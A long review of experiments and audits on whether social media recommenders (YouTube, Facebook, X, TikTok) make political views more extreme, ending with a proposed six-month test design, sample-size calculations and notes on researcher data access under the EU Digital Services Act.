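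Suppose a woman would watch videos averaging +0.10 if YouTube had no recommender. With recommendations, she picks the most partisan video on every list, and her average rises to +0.20. A bot that takes the top suggestion each time averages +0.14. The experiment would show the recommendations as 0.06 *milder* than her own choices, even though having them doubled her average. It would give the same result if, without YouTube's suggestions, she would instead have relied on links from Gab and averaged +0.25.

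The three rules are also no more realistic than those used in earlier audits, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had said were of limited use for studying radicalization. Two of those researchers also worked on the bot experiment, which avoids part of the problem by starting from real users' watch histories.

The experiment also left out people who watched mainly moderate right-wing videos. They are among the people who matter most to Tufekci's theory, since they would be the obvious candidates for a push to the far right. The experiment tested centrists, people who already watched at least some far-right videos and, in a supplementary run, people on the far left.

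In early 2023, a far-right viewer who stopped choosing videos and let YouTube pick them would on average have ended up with milder ones than she had been choosing. This is strong evidence against Tufekci's account of autoplay as a description of YouTube at that time, but it doesn't show what people would watch if YouTube made no suggestions.

### Changing what YouTube recommends

A better way to separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices is to change real people's recommendations at random and see whether their viewing changes. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) did this with a browser extension between November 2022 and January 2023. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos.

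For the first week, the extension only recorded what people did. Then, for one group, it secretly played a news video in a background tab every ten minutes while their browser was open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. YouTube counted these videos in the person's watch history. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change. The treatments stopped after two weeks, and the extension kept recording for one more week.

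In the group with the hidden videos, news rose from 7.9% to 16.4% of recommendations and from 4.5% to 18.7% of what people watched. The control group's news viewing stayed around 4%, and the banner had no detectable effect. So YouTube's recommendations can change what people watch and don't just reflect their existing tastes.

Yu and colleagues also compared how recommendations and viewing affect each other from one day to the next. When news's share of a person's recommendations rose by one percentage point, its share of what she watched the next day rose by 0.16 points. When its share of what she watched rose by one point, its share of her recommendations the next day rose by only 0.02 points. They conclude that recommendations affect viewing more strongly than the reverse.

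That comparison may exaggerate the difference. The extension recorded about 50 recommendations for every video watched, so the share of news varies much more from day to day in viewing than in recommendations. For someone who watches three videos a day, one news video is a third of the total. This random variation usually makes an influence look weaker than it is. But the last week is some evidence against a strong effect of recommendations, because news still made up 19.0% of them but only 8.7% of viewing. The team points out that for most participants this was the week of Christmas or New Year.

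The political slant of people's viewing changed too. For very conservative participants, the average slant of the news and political videos YouTube recommended fell from +0.35 before the treatment to +0.24 afterwards, and the average slant of those they watched fell from +0.59 to +0.46. Fewer people were active in the last week, so these figures are less certain. The videos they watched were still well to the right of those YouTube recommended. A recommender can apparently shift conservatives' viewing towards the centre without changing their preference for videos from their own side.

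The experiment changed how much balanced news people saw, not how extreme their recommendations were. It had no detectable effect on how much they watched channels that experts class as radical or conspiratorial. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations influence viewing in general, but weak evidence about whether they could lead someone to an extremist channel.

### People whose views became more extreme

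Most of these studies describe large groups in which few people were becoming more extreme. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) looked for people who were becoming more extreme and examined what they had watched. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how far respondents would support illegal or violent action for their side on issues such as abortion and immigration. They labelled 158 people "more extreme" because their support had risen much more than average. They then compared the 52 of these who had watched enough on YouTube to study with 286 people whose views had been stable.

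The 52 people whose attitudes became more extreme watched videos with about 13% more grievance language and 7% more angry language. Over the year, both kinds of language became less common in what they watched. The authors report falls of 31% for anger and 20% for grievance, though their quarterly figures imply about 27% and 37%. In the stable group, angry language rose by 11%. If viewing influenced the 52, it seems to have done so without escalating.

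Even that is uncertain, because the team asked each person about two issues and used whichever answer had shifted more towards extremism, which tends to pick up chance swings. People got the label if their shift was more than one standard deviation above the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people are always above that line, so the 14% who got the label might include many who had just answered carelessly one year. The team also counted words in titles and transcripts, so a calm argument for violence would score low for anger.

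Chandio and Nithyanand had no record of recommendations, so they couldn't test whether YouTube had suggested the angrier videos. But they found that when the channels this group favoured became angrier, the group's viewing tended to become angrier within three days, and the reverse was also true. Creators and viewers may be encouraging each other. Both may also have been reacting to the news, since anger peaked around the time of the Russian invasion of Ukraine and many of the channels belonged to news organizations such as CNN and Fox.

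### The average viewer and the small group at risk

*Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) gives a different impression of this field. It covered 23 studies of YouTube, of which 14 implicated the recommender in leading people to problematic content, seven had mixed results and only two cleared it. But it is easier to show that recommendations *can* lead to such content than to show that they lead ordinary viewers there. The review also came out before the bot experiment and the final version of Chen and colleagues' study.

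More recent interpretations favour the user-choice explanation. *The cultural ecology of social media* attributes radicalization on YouTube mainly to preferences people already have, and extreme content to the incentives of creators competing for like-minded audiences. This seems mostly right for the average viewer. Researchers using different methods all find that few people watch extremist channels, that most who do seek them out, and that long sessions don't lead people to watch more of them.

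Critics object that the average viewer was never the main concern. Ballard's *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem* (2023) argues that the algorithm may now promote harmful videos only to the people most likely to believe them. Aaron Shaw, who wrote a commentary on Chen and colleagues' study, says YouTube is still hospitable to hateful and conspiracist content, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Social Media Extremism and Radicalization* (2023). Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reports that he also wants YouTube to stop earning money from such content.

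Defenders of the user-choice explanation can reply that people who subscribe to a white supremacist channel would watch it anyway, and that in the bot experiment, the heaviest far-right viewers got the mildest recommendations compared with their own choices. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that YouTube makes committed viewers more extreme, but it doesn't address Ballard's complaint that YouTube helps extremist channels keep an audience and earn money. That could be true even if viewers don't become more extreme.

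It also leaves out people who have the resentment but haven't yet found the channels. If recommendations pushed one user in a thousand towards extremism, that would be 250,000 of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users. A sample the size of Chen and colleagues' would have a 31% chance of including none of them. The older Nielsen panel would include about 310, but its averages could easily hide them, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues warned that their study of it offers little evidence about the radicalization of individuals or small groups.

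Ballard adds that research on YouTube mostly covers American channels in English, and points to Mexican "news" channels that repeat conspiracy theories from the president's broadcasts. The two Nielsen studies, Chen and colleagues' study, the news experiment and the survey of changing attitudes all used only American participants.

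## Whether recommendations make people's views more extreme

Most studies of YouTube and TikTok recorded what people saw but didn't measure how their beliefs changed. To find out whether recommendations change beliefs, researchers have to randomly vary what people see and then ask them what they think. Several teams have done this, some on real feeds and others on imitations of YouTube and news sites. Most found small effects on opinions or none.

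These experiments address the last of the four claims about echo chambers, that people's beliefs grow more and more extreme, but most test only part of it. They typically compare the views of people with two different feeds only once, at the end. This can show whether one feed left people with more extreme views than the other, but not whether their views were still changing.

### A copy of YouTube

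In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked and worked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans. Three tested whether recommending videos that match people's existing views changes their opinions. One used real YouTube videos about gun control, and two used videos about the minimum wage.

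Each participant watched an assigned video, then chose each next one from four recommendations, for up to five videos in total. Participants could skip ahead after 30 seconds. For some of them, chosen at random, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The others got two from each side. The team had surveyed everyone a week earlier and divided them into liberal, moderate and conservative thirds. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

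The team measured opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In one of the minimum-wage experiments, conservatives ended up 0.03 further right with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 further right. None of the other comparisons between slanted and balanced recommendations showed a clear effect on policy opinions. For conservatives in the gun control experiment, the 95% interval for the effect went no higher than 0.04. That would be like one person in six moving one step to the right on every five-point question.

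The slanted recommendations changed what people watched, but by less than one might expect when three out of four suggestions favored one side. They raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of an extra liberal video for the average liberal and half of an extra conservative video for the average conservative. The effect was small partly because the recommendations matched the last video chosen rather than the viewer's own politics. A liberal who picked the one conservative video on her list would get three conservative suggestions next. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about what would happen to someone who saw only her own side.

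The fourth experiment is the closest test so far of Tufekci's claim about people's minds. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, as if on autoplay. Some sequences stayed equally extreme and others grew more extreme. Liberals and conservatives saw videos from their own side, and moderates saw one side or the other. The increasingly extreme sequences did not have a detectably different effect from the constant ones in any of these groups. The videos could still persuade people, since moderates' opinions shifted according to which side they watched.

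This result counts against the idea that increasingly extreme recommendations are especially likely to radicalize people, but the experiment was small. If the groups were about equal in size, only about 170 liberals or conservatives and fewer than 90 moderates watched each sequence. Liu and colleagues calculate that their other experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, but they give no such figure for this one. People in the most liberal third may also have started too near the end of the scale to move much further. The minimum wage is also an unlikely subject for radicalization. For ethical reasons, the team avoided white nationalism and vaccines, which are among the topics that worry critics most.

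The team had to construct the escalating sequences itself. When it scored the transcripts of videos that YouTube actually recommended, it found that extreme videos led to slightly milder ones, as would happen if recommendations drifted back toward an average.

### News about migration in Germany and the United States

Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, found that recommendations that matched participants' views made some participants' opinions more extreme. They ran nearly identical experiments with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. Participants read five articles about migration, choosing each from six suggestions. The team removed the names of the news outlets, which ranged from mainstream newspapers to partisan sites such as Breitbart.

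A congenial recommender suggested articles that people with similar politics had rated highly in an earlier survey, along with articles like those the reader had already chosen. A balanced version drew half its survey-based suggestions from people with different politics. A control group got random articles. Everyone then answered 12 questions about refugees and immigration, and the team measured how far each person's answers were from the middle, on a scale three points wide.

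The congenial recommender increased this distance among politically moderate readers in both countries. Based on the published coefficients, a reader at the political centre ended up about 0.13 points further from the middle in Germany and 0.14 in the United States than with random articles. That is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, a reasonably large effect for five articles. For readers who were already far to the left or right, the estimated effect was about zero or slightly negative.

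Finding the same pattern in two countries is encouraging, but the evidence that *only* moderates are affected is weak. The difference between moderates and more extreme readers was not statistically significant in either country. The main coefficient, 0.17 in both countries, is also very uncertain, with intervals from just above zero to about 0.3.

The experiments tested whether congenial exposure makes beliefs more extreme than random exposure does, but not whether recommendations that grow more extreme make people more extreme. The team also measured how far beliefs were from the middle but not in which direction, so a mild supporter of immigration who became a firm opponent would count as more extreme.

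The congenial recommender didn't increase affective polarization, meaning dislike of the opposing political side, in either country. In Germany, the balanced recommender lowered it among moderates, by about 5 points out of 100 for a reader at the centre, but raised it among the most extreme readers. In the United States, the balanced recommender had no clear effect on it.

Readers also undid some of the balancing through their choice of articles. Left-wing Germans read an average of 2.8 articles that people like them had endorsed, with both the congenial and the balanced recommender. Right-wing Americans read 4.8 with the congenial recommender and 2.0 with the balanced one. Recommending a wider range of articles will not necessarily change what everyone reads.

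### Reducing like-minded posts on Facebook in 2020

People read those articles for a few minutes in a survey. The largest experiment on a real platform dates from the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics alter people's Facebook feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report on 23,377 users in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, Facebook ranked posts from friends, pages and groups with similar politics lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of those who enrolled. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

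None of the eight measures of political attitudes, which included ideological extremity and affective polarization, changed detectably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the team could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any measure. The team also tested 272 subgroup effects, such as those among people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

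Over three months, people who saw fewer posts that fit their views did not, on average, move back towards the middle. They should have if such posts keep people's views from weakening.

The reduction in *political* content was much smaller than these percentages suggest, however. An average participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. But a post counted as like-minded based on who wrote it, so a conservative participant's total included a conservative cousin's holiday photos. Only about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook was about politics. If that held for these posts, the experiment removed three or four political posts a day. Many of the replacements came from sources without a clear leaning, so participants didn't see much more from their political opponents.

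### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A companion experiment in 2020 replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes either. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off does not simply undo the effect of switching it on. Their 2023 experiment on X tested both. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

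The table shows the effect of switching feeds, compared with staying on the same feed. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets where the effect was clear. Positive numbers in the first four rows mean more conservative or pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All policy and current-affairs attitudes | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
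| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Seeing investigations of Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one moved their opinions to the right, while the reverse switch had no detectable effect. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25% thought the investigations of Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

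This is good evidence that a real platform's recommender can change political opinions, but not that it makes them more extreme. Gauthier and colleagues report that the shift was mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed, but they didn't measure how far anyone was from the political centre. They also asked about policies, Trump and Ukraine only at the end, so the study doesn't show whether opinions shifted in the first week and then stopped or were still shifting in the seventh.

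The accounts people followed may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Among users whose algorithm the team switched on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the newly switched users had gone back to a chronological feed, conservative accounts' share of it would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of those who had stayed. Someone who has used the algorithm for years has presumably already followed many accounts because of it, and those accounts remain in the feed after it is turned off.

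That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. If years on the algorithmic feed lead people to follow conservative accounts, its long-time users should follow them much more often than people on the chronological feed. The figures were only about 10% and 8%. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the pattern, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that people who change a default setting may also differ in personality and react differently to new content.

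### More or less hostility

Switching feeds changes many things at once, including how much entertainment people see. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, Science, 2025) describes an experiment that changed only one kind of content. In summer 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension passed each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile.

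After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed the feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of the treated group. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the team avoided removing posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

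The study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports how people rated the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). The team compares each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike, which makes it sound larger than about two degrees out of 100. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but the team found no clear difference in emotions in the survey afterwards.

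The second of these experiments comes close to the popular idea of an echo chamber, since people saw more angry posts from their own side and came to like their opponents less. But people can dislike the other party more without changing their policy opinions, and the team reported no effect on how extreme those opinions were. The experiment also didn't compare X's algorithm with an alternative, because even the control groups saw X's usual ranking. So its results don't contradict those of Gauthier and colleagues, who found that X's algorithm as a whole left affective polarization unchanged.

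*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and longest test. It ran for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds unchanged or applied one of five new rankings to all three. One ranking promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

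On average, the new rankings shrank the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. They also reduced a broader index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The two rankings just described reduced it most, by 0.042 and 0.044. The rankings had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy with the other side. The affective polarization result is barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the ten had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false positive. But the estimated effect was in the same direction for all five rankings and is similar in size to those in earlier experiments, so it is probably real.

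### The dispute over small and null results

Researchers disagree about whether such results show that recommenders have little influence on beliefs, or only that experiments are bad at detecting it.

Liu and colleagues give the best reasons for taking the null results seriously. An average session in their experiments lasted 23 minutes. When they reviewed ten years of comparable persuasion experiments in the journal PNAS, they found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many of those experiments still changed people's opinions. Their own method could also detect persuasion. Among moderates, the side taken by the first video had effects two to three times as large as the smallest effect of slanted recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. If recommendations affected ordinary people powerfully enough to radicalize billions, as Tufekci wrote they might, it's hard to see why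 nine thousand people would show so little sign of it. The Facebook experiment adds evidence from three months on a real platform with a much larger sample.

Critics can reply that the experiments made only small changes to what people saw. Half a video and three or four political posts a day are a small part of anyone's political information, even if they are a large share of a feed. Nyhan and colleagues point out that social media provides little of most people's information compared with television and friends. But if cutting like-minded posts by a third hardly alters a person's political information, Facebook's ranking may not alter it much in everyday use either.

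The argument about short exposure is stronger, and it depends on whether small effects add up. Suppose one evening of slanted videos shifts a person's views by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too little for any of Liu and colleagues' experiments to detect reliably. If the effect never faded, 30 such evenings would shift her views by 0.30, enough to turn a moderate into a partisan. But if half of the accumulated shift faded before each new evening, the total would never exceed 0.02, and a single session can't show which of these would happen.

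The limited evidence mostly suggests that the effects fade, or at least level off. In the reranking experiment on X, the effect on anger had disappeared by the final survey. In the newest experiment, six months of altered feeds changed people's feelings no more than a week did on X, although the treatments were different and a gentler one might take longer to have the same effect. Stray and colleagues think they measured a stable state, because in the industry's experience users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. If they're right, the effect had stopped growing. That is evidence against a continuing rise but not proof, because a feed designed to calm people may behave differently from one that keeps getting more extreme.

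Another objection is that most participants had already used these platforms for years. If a recommender changes people's views early on, an experiment that switches it off for a few weeks will find no effect, and the results from X fit this. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't capture the effects of earlier use. Their results were no different for people who had joined Facebook more recently, which is some evidence against the objection, but few American adults were new to Facebook in 2020.

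Removing content may also have less effect than adding it. For ethical reasons, the Facebook team reduced like-minded posts instead of increasing them, and warned that the two effects might not be symmetrical. The reranking experiment on X offers some support for this concern. Cutting hostile posts by 91% warmed people's feelings by about two degrees, while increasing them by only 23% cooled feelings by slightly more. The intervals are so wide that the difference could be due to chance, and the added posts may have been more prominent than the ones that disappeared. Still, the Facebook result doesn't show that increasing like-minded content would be harmless.

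Stray and colleagues object more broadly that small experiments miss effects on whole networks. A participant's friends still see the old feed and keep sharing the old posts. If everyone got the new feed, people who had become less hostile would share less hostile material, which would calm others. Creators would also adapt to the new ranking, and the change would reach phones, where most people use social media and where the browser extension didn't work.

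This is reasonable, but the feedback would have to be very strong to turn small effects into large ones. Suppose that whenever people's feelings improve by one degree, what they share improves everyone else's by a further m degrees. A direct effect of 1.5 degrees then grows to 1.5/(1 − m), which is about 1.9 degrees if m is 0.2. To reach 10 degrees, m would have to be 0.85. None of these experiments measured m. They could also understate the harm from a recommender that makes feeds worse, because feedback would amplify that too.

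Separating congenial content from hostile content resolves some of the conflict between the experiments. The Facebook experiment cut like-minded posts by a third, but uvincil posts fell only from 3.15% of what people saw to 2.81%. Affective polarization didn't change, although the team says it could have detected an effect of 0.019 standard deviations, which is smaller than the one Stray and colleagues found. The reranking experiment on X cut hostile posts by 91%, and feelings did change. So it may matter less whether people hear from their own side than whether their own side is hostile to the other. If so, an echo chamber in the loose sense would do little harm to how people feel about their opponents, as long as the conversation inside it stayed civil. The German and American news experiments complicate this a little, because congenial articles affected moderates' opinions but not their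 dislike of opponents.

Liu and colleagues can't rule out larger effects on a small, highly susceptible group, although they found no differences by age, education, political interest or YouTube use. They had trouble recruiting as many participants as they did, and doubt that much larger experiments of this kind are possible.

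## How to design a test for escalation

A test of the strict claim has to follow the same people for months and track both what they see and what they believe. In a 2023 article on feedback loops, Stray and colleagues proposed a version of this with three separate experiments, each lasting perhaps six months. These would test how engagement changes recommendations, how recommendations change beliefs, and how beliefs change engagement. A single experiment is enough to test the strict claim, because it only concerns whether recommendations make things more extreme, by whatever route.

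### The participants and their feeds

A test could study YouTube users in Germany, since most research on real YouTube users covers Americans. The researchers would recruit two groups of adults. The first would represent ordinary users who watch at least some political videos. The second, chosen in advance as at risk, would be people who score in the top fifth on hostility towards women but subscribe to no alternative or extremist channels. Such hostility strongly predicted extremist viewing in the United States, but a pilot would have to check whether it does in Germany.

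A browser extension records everyone's normal use for two weeks. The researchers then clear each participant's watch history, with permission, and randomly assign her to one of three feeds for six months:

- **Personalized:** YouTube's usual recommendations.
- **Non-personalized:** what YouTube would suggest to a browser in Germany with no history, on the homepage and beside the same video.
- **Chronological:** the newest videos from channels she subscribes to.

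One objection is that long-time users have already moved as far as the recommender will take them. Clearing their history only partly answers it, because they keep their subscriptions and opinions.

Researchers have to specify beforehand that the main comparison is between the first two feeds, because different baselines can lead to different conclusions. EU law helps a little by requiring large platforms to offer a version of their recommendations without profiling. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) add that a platform should not keep profiling a user while that version is on.

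### What to measure each month

Researchers take the first measurements two weeks after the switch, when the feeds have had time to settle, and then repeat them monthly for six months.

To measure what YouTube offers, the extension records every recommendation shown on screen. A survey before the study establishes which side each user is on, and the score is movement towards the extreme on that side (g × s). Participants in the exact centre have no side, so the researchers analyse their distance from the centre separately. Raters also score hostility and support for violence, which the slant score doesn't measure. They rate a shuffled sample from all feeds and months in one batch at the end, so that a change in their standards can't be mistaken for a trend in the recommendations.

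Measuring what people choose takes more care, because someone who is offered more extreme videos will watch more of them even if her taste hasn't changed. Stray and colleagues suggest measuring how likely a user is to watch at least two minutes of a video the platform offered, given its position in the feed and how extreme it was. The extension also records videos that people reach through searches and outside links.

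A short monthly survey measures what people *believe*, covering policy, feelings towards the other side and support for political violence. Stray and colleagues suggest measuring support for violence with an existing questionnaire, the Sympathy for Violent Radicalization Scale. The survey must also go to people who stop using the assigned feed. Otherwise, if the strongest partisans get bored with the non-personalized feed and leave, the average partisanship measured in that group will fall even though nobody's views have changed.

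### The number that decides it

Before the study starts, the researchers publish the model they will use. For what YouTube offers, it could be

E = a + bt + cP + dPt

E is the average extremity of a person's recommendations, t is the number of months since the first reading, and P is 1 for the personalized feed and 0 for the non-personalized one. The number c is the gap between the feeds at the first reading, and d is how much faster extremity rises each month with personalization. Starting levels and trends can also vary from person to person in the model.

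Suppose average extremity rises from 0.30 to 0.33 over six months in the non-personalized group and from 0.40 to 0.52 in the personalized group. The starting gap, c, is 0.10. Extremity rises by 0.005 a month in the first group and 0.020 in the second, so the difference in monthly rates, d, is 0.015. A news event or a flood of new extreme videos would affect both groups, so subtracting one rate from the other removes much of its influence from d.

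The researchers should require a rise in the personalized group as well as a positive d. If the personalized group stayed at 0.40 while the other fell from 0.40 to 0.31, d would also be 0.015, but nobody's recommendations would have become more extreme. They should also require that d still be positive in the last three months, because YouTube has to relearn each person's tastes after her history is cleared.

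The same model works for beliefs and for the range of what people see. These patterns would support each of the four claims:

| Claim | Pattern in the personalized group, compared with the non-personalized one |
|---|---|
| Congenial exposure | A larger share of items from the user's own side, with or without a trend |
| Narrowing | A range of items that shrinks faster, whatever their average |
| Escalation of exposure | Recommendations that become more extreme, and do so faster |
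| Escalation of belief | Survey answers that move towards the user's own extreme, and do so faster |

The strict claim requires the first pattern and either the third or the fourth. If recommendations grow more extreme but beliefs don't, the stronger material YouTube offers people isn't changing their beliefs, at least within six months. If beliefs grow more extreme while recommendations stay level, a steady supply of content people already agree with may be enough to make their beliefs more extreme. If both rise equally fast in all three groups, personalization isn't the cause.

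### How many people it takes

The rarer the outcome, the larger the study has to be. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a recommendation leads to a problematic channel, the number of independent recommendations needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups. The 7.85 comes from two conventional standards, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling 1.2% from 2.5%, the rise in problematic channels that 100,000 sock puppets met on YouTube, takes about 1,700 recommendations per group. Telling 0.01% from 0.02% takes about 235,000. (In the American study that counted rabbit holes, 0.01% was the share of video visits that met all four conditions.)

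These figures are too low in practice, because recommendations to the same account resemble each other. With m recommendations per account and a correlation of r between them, n must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. For 20 recommendations and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9. The first comparison then requires about 4,900 recommendations from 245 accounts per group, and the second about 683,000 from 34,000 accounts.

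Recording more recommendations from each person helps only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.1, the first comparison would still need about 170 accounts per group, and the second about 23,500, even with unlimited recommendations per account. Few outside teams could recruit that many, so rabbit-hole steps are a poor main outcome for them.

An average score is easier to work with. The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference in trend of d is

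n = 2 × 7.85 × (v + e²/S) / d²

where v is how much people's true monthly trends vary (as a variance), e is the random variation in one person's monthly score, and S reflects how far apart in time the readings are. For seven monthly readings S is 28, and for four it is 5. Suppose e is 0.15, trends have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the researchers want to detect a d of 0.01. Then they need about 190 people per group over six months. For the check on the last three months alone, they need about 770.

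If a quarter of participants drop out, the study must recruit about 1,030 people per feed in each population for 770 to finish. With three feeds and two populations, that comes to about 6,200 people, which is between the sizes of the two largest recent experiments on X and other feeds. The group at risk needs 770 people per feed of its own, because a large total sample reveals little about that group if it includes few of its members. With the same random variation, a study of this size could detect a trend in beliefs of about 0.005 a month, or 0.03 over six months.

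Estimates from a pilot should replace these invented values. Phone use could change them most, because the extension can't alter feeds on phones. If half of people's viewing is on phones, the difference between the feeds might be half as large, and the study would need four times as many people.

### The smallest rise that matters

Researchers have to choose d, the expected effect size, before seeing the data. If they choose a large value, the calculation calls for a smaller sample. That makes the study cheaper, but it may miss a smaller effect and lead them to report that they found nothing.

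One way to judge a monthly rate of increase is to project it over several years. If someone's recommendations start at +0.3 and rise by 0.01 a month, they would reach +0.9 in five years, which seems worth worrying about. At 0.001 a month, they would reach only +0.36. Choosing a threshold is still partly a value judgment, and a smaller rise might matter if the videos at the end of it call for violence. Ideally, a critic and a defender of YouTube would agree on the threshold and publish it before the test, so that neither could dismiss the result afterwards by changing the standard.

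A result that isn't statistically significant can then either be evidence against a rise large enough to matter or leave the question open. Suppose the study is just large enough to detect a d of 0.01. If the estimate is 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.008, the interval excludes 0.01, so the result is good evidence against a rise of the size that both sides agreed would matter. If the estimate is 0.005, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.012, the result is also not significant, but a rise of 0.01 is still possible, so the study doesn't settle the dispute. Even if the true rise is exactly 0.01, a study with 80% power fails to detect it one time in five.

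To detect large changes in a small number of people, the researchers should also register a second outcome, such as the share of participants whose score rises by more than 0.3. With 770 people per group, the study could reliably detect an increase in that share from 1% to 3%, but detecting an increase from 1% to 2% would require about 2,300 per group. So the study could refute the claim that personalization steadily pushes the typical at-risk person towards the extreme, but it could not rule out that personalization does this to one in a hundred.

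### Who could run it

A platform is best placed to run this test. YouTube can change recommendations on phones, include millions of people and find 34,000 accounts per group without recruiting anyone. Morosini and colleagues rate randomized experiments by platforms as the strongest evidence about cause, but note that they are rare and depend on the company being willing to run them. The company also has an interest in the result. In Meta's 2020 election studies, researchers could test only changes that the company had approved beforehand, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The company could reduce this problem by signing an agreement, before the data came in, to publish whatever the result.

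Researchers can use a browser extension to change feeds without the platform's permission, as the experiment that reranked hostile posts on X showed. Its participants received $20, installed the extension themselves and knew that their feeds would change, though not in which direction. Those with less hostile feeds spent less time on X. People could also spend less time on YouTube if its recommendations weren't personalized, so researchers should report the total number of extreme videos people see as well as the average score. A feed could raise the average and still lower the total if people watched much less.

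The third possibility is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with over 45 million users in the EU to give researchers data. Researchers can apply for public data, but X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters, according to conference notes on snurb.info. National regulators must vet researchers before they can get data that platforms keep private.

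The private route opened on 28 October 2025 and has been slow. It had drawn 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Regulators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

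The bar for getting platform data is high. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how they applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content, prompted by Romania's 2024 presidential election. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator rejected their application on five of seven criteria. They hadn't proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. They now advise applicants to treat the application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

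Even successful applicants get only data and can't assign people to feeds. But platforms constantly run trials on their own users, and Bruns notes that researchers have asked for the records. If YouTube has kept some users on a less personalized feed for months, as Twitter did with its chronological group, those records could supply most of the data this study needs, except users' beliefs. Applicants may not know whether such a group exists, but the implementing rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, let them request data that a platform's published catalogue doesn't list.

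Regulators might create another opportunity to test for escalation. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed over a "rabbit hole effect", and TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Ruffino, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). If TikTok does change the feed, it could do so for a random half of users first and let outsiders compare the two groups.

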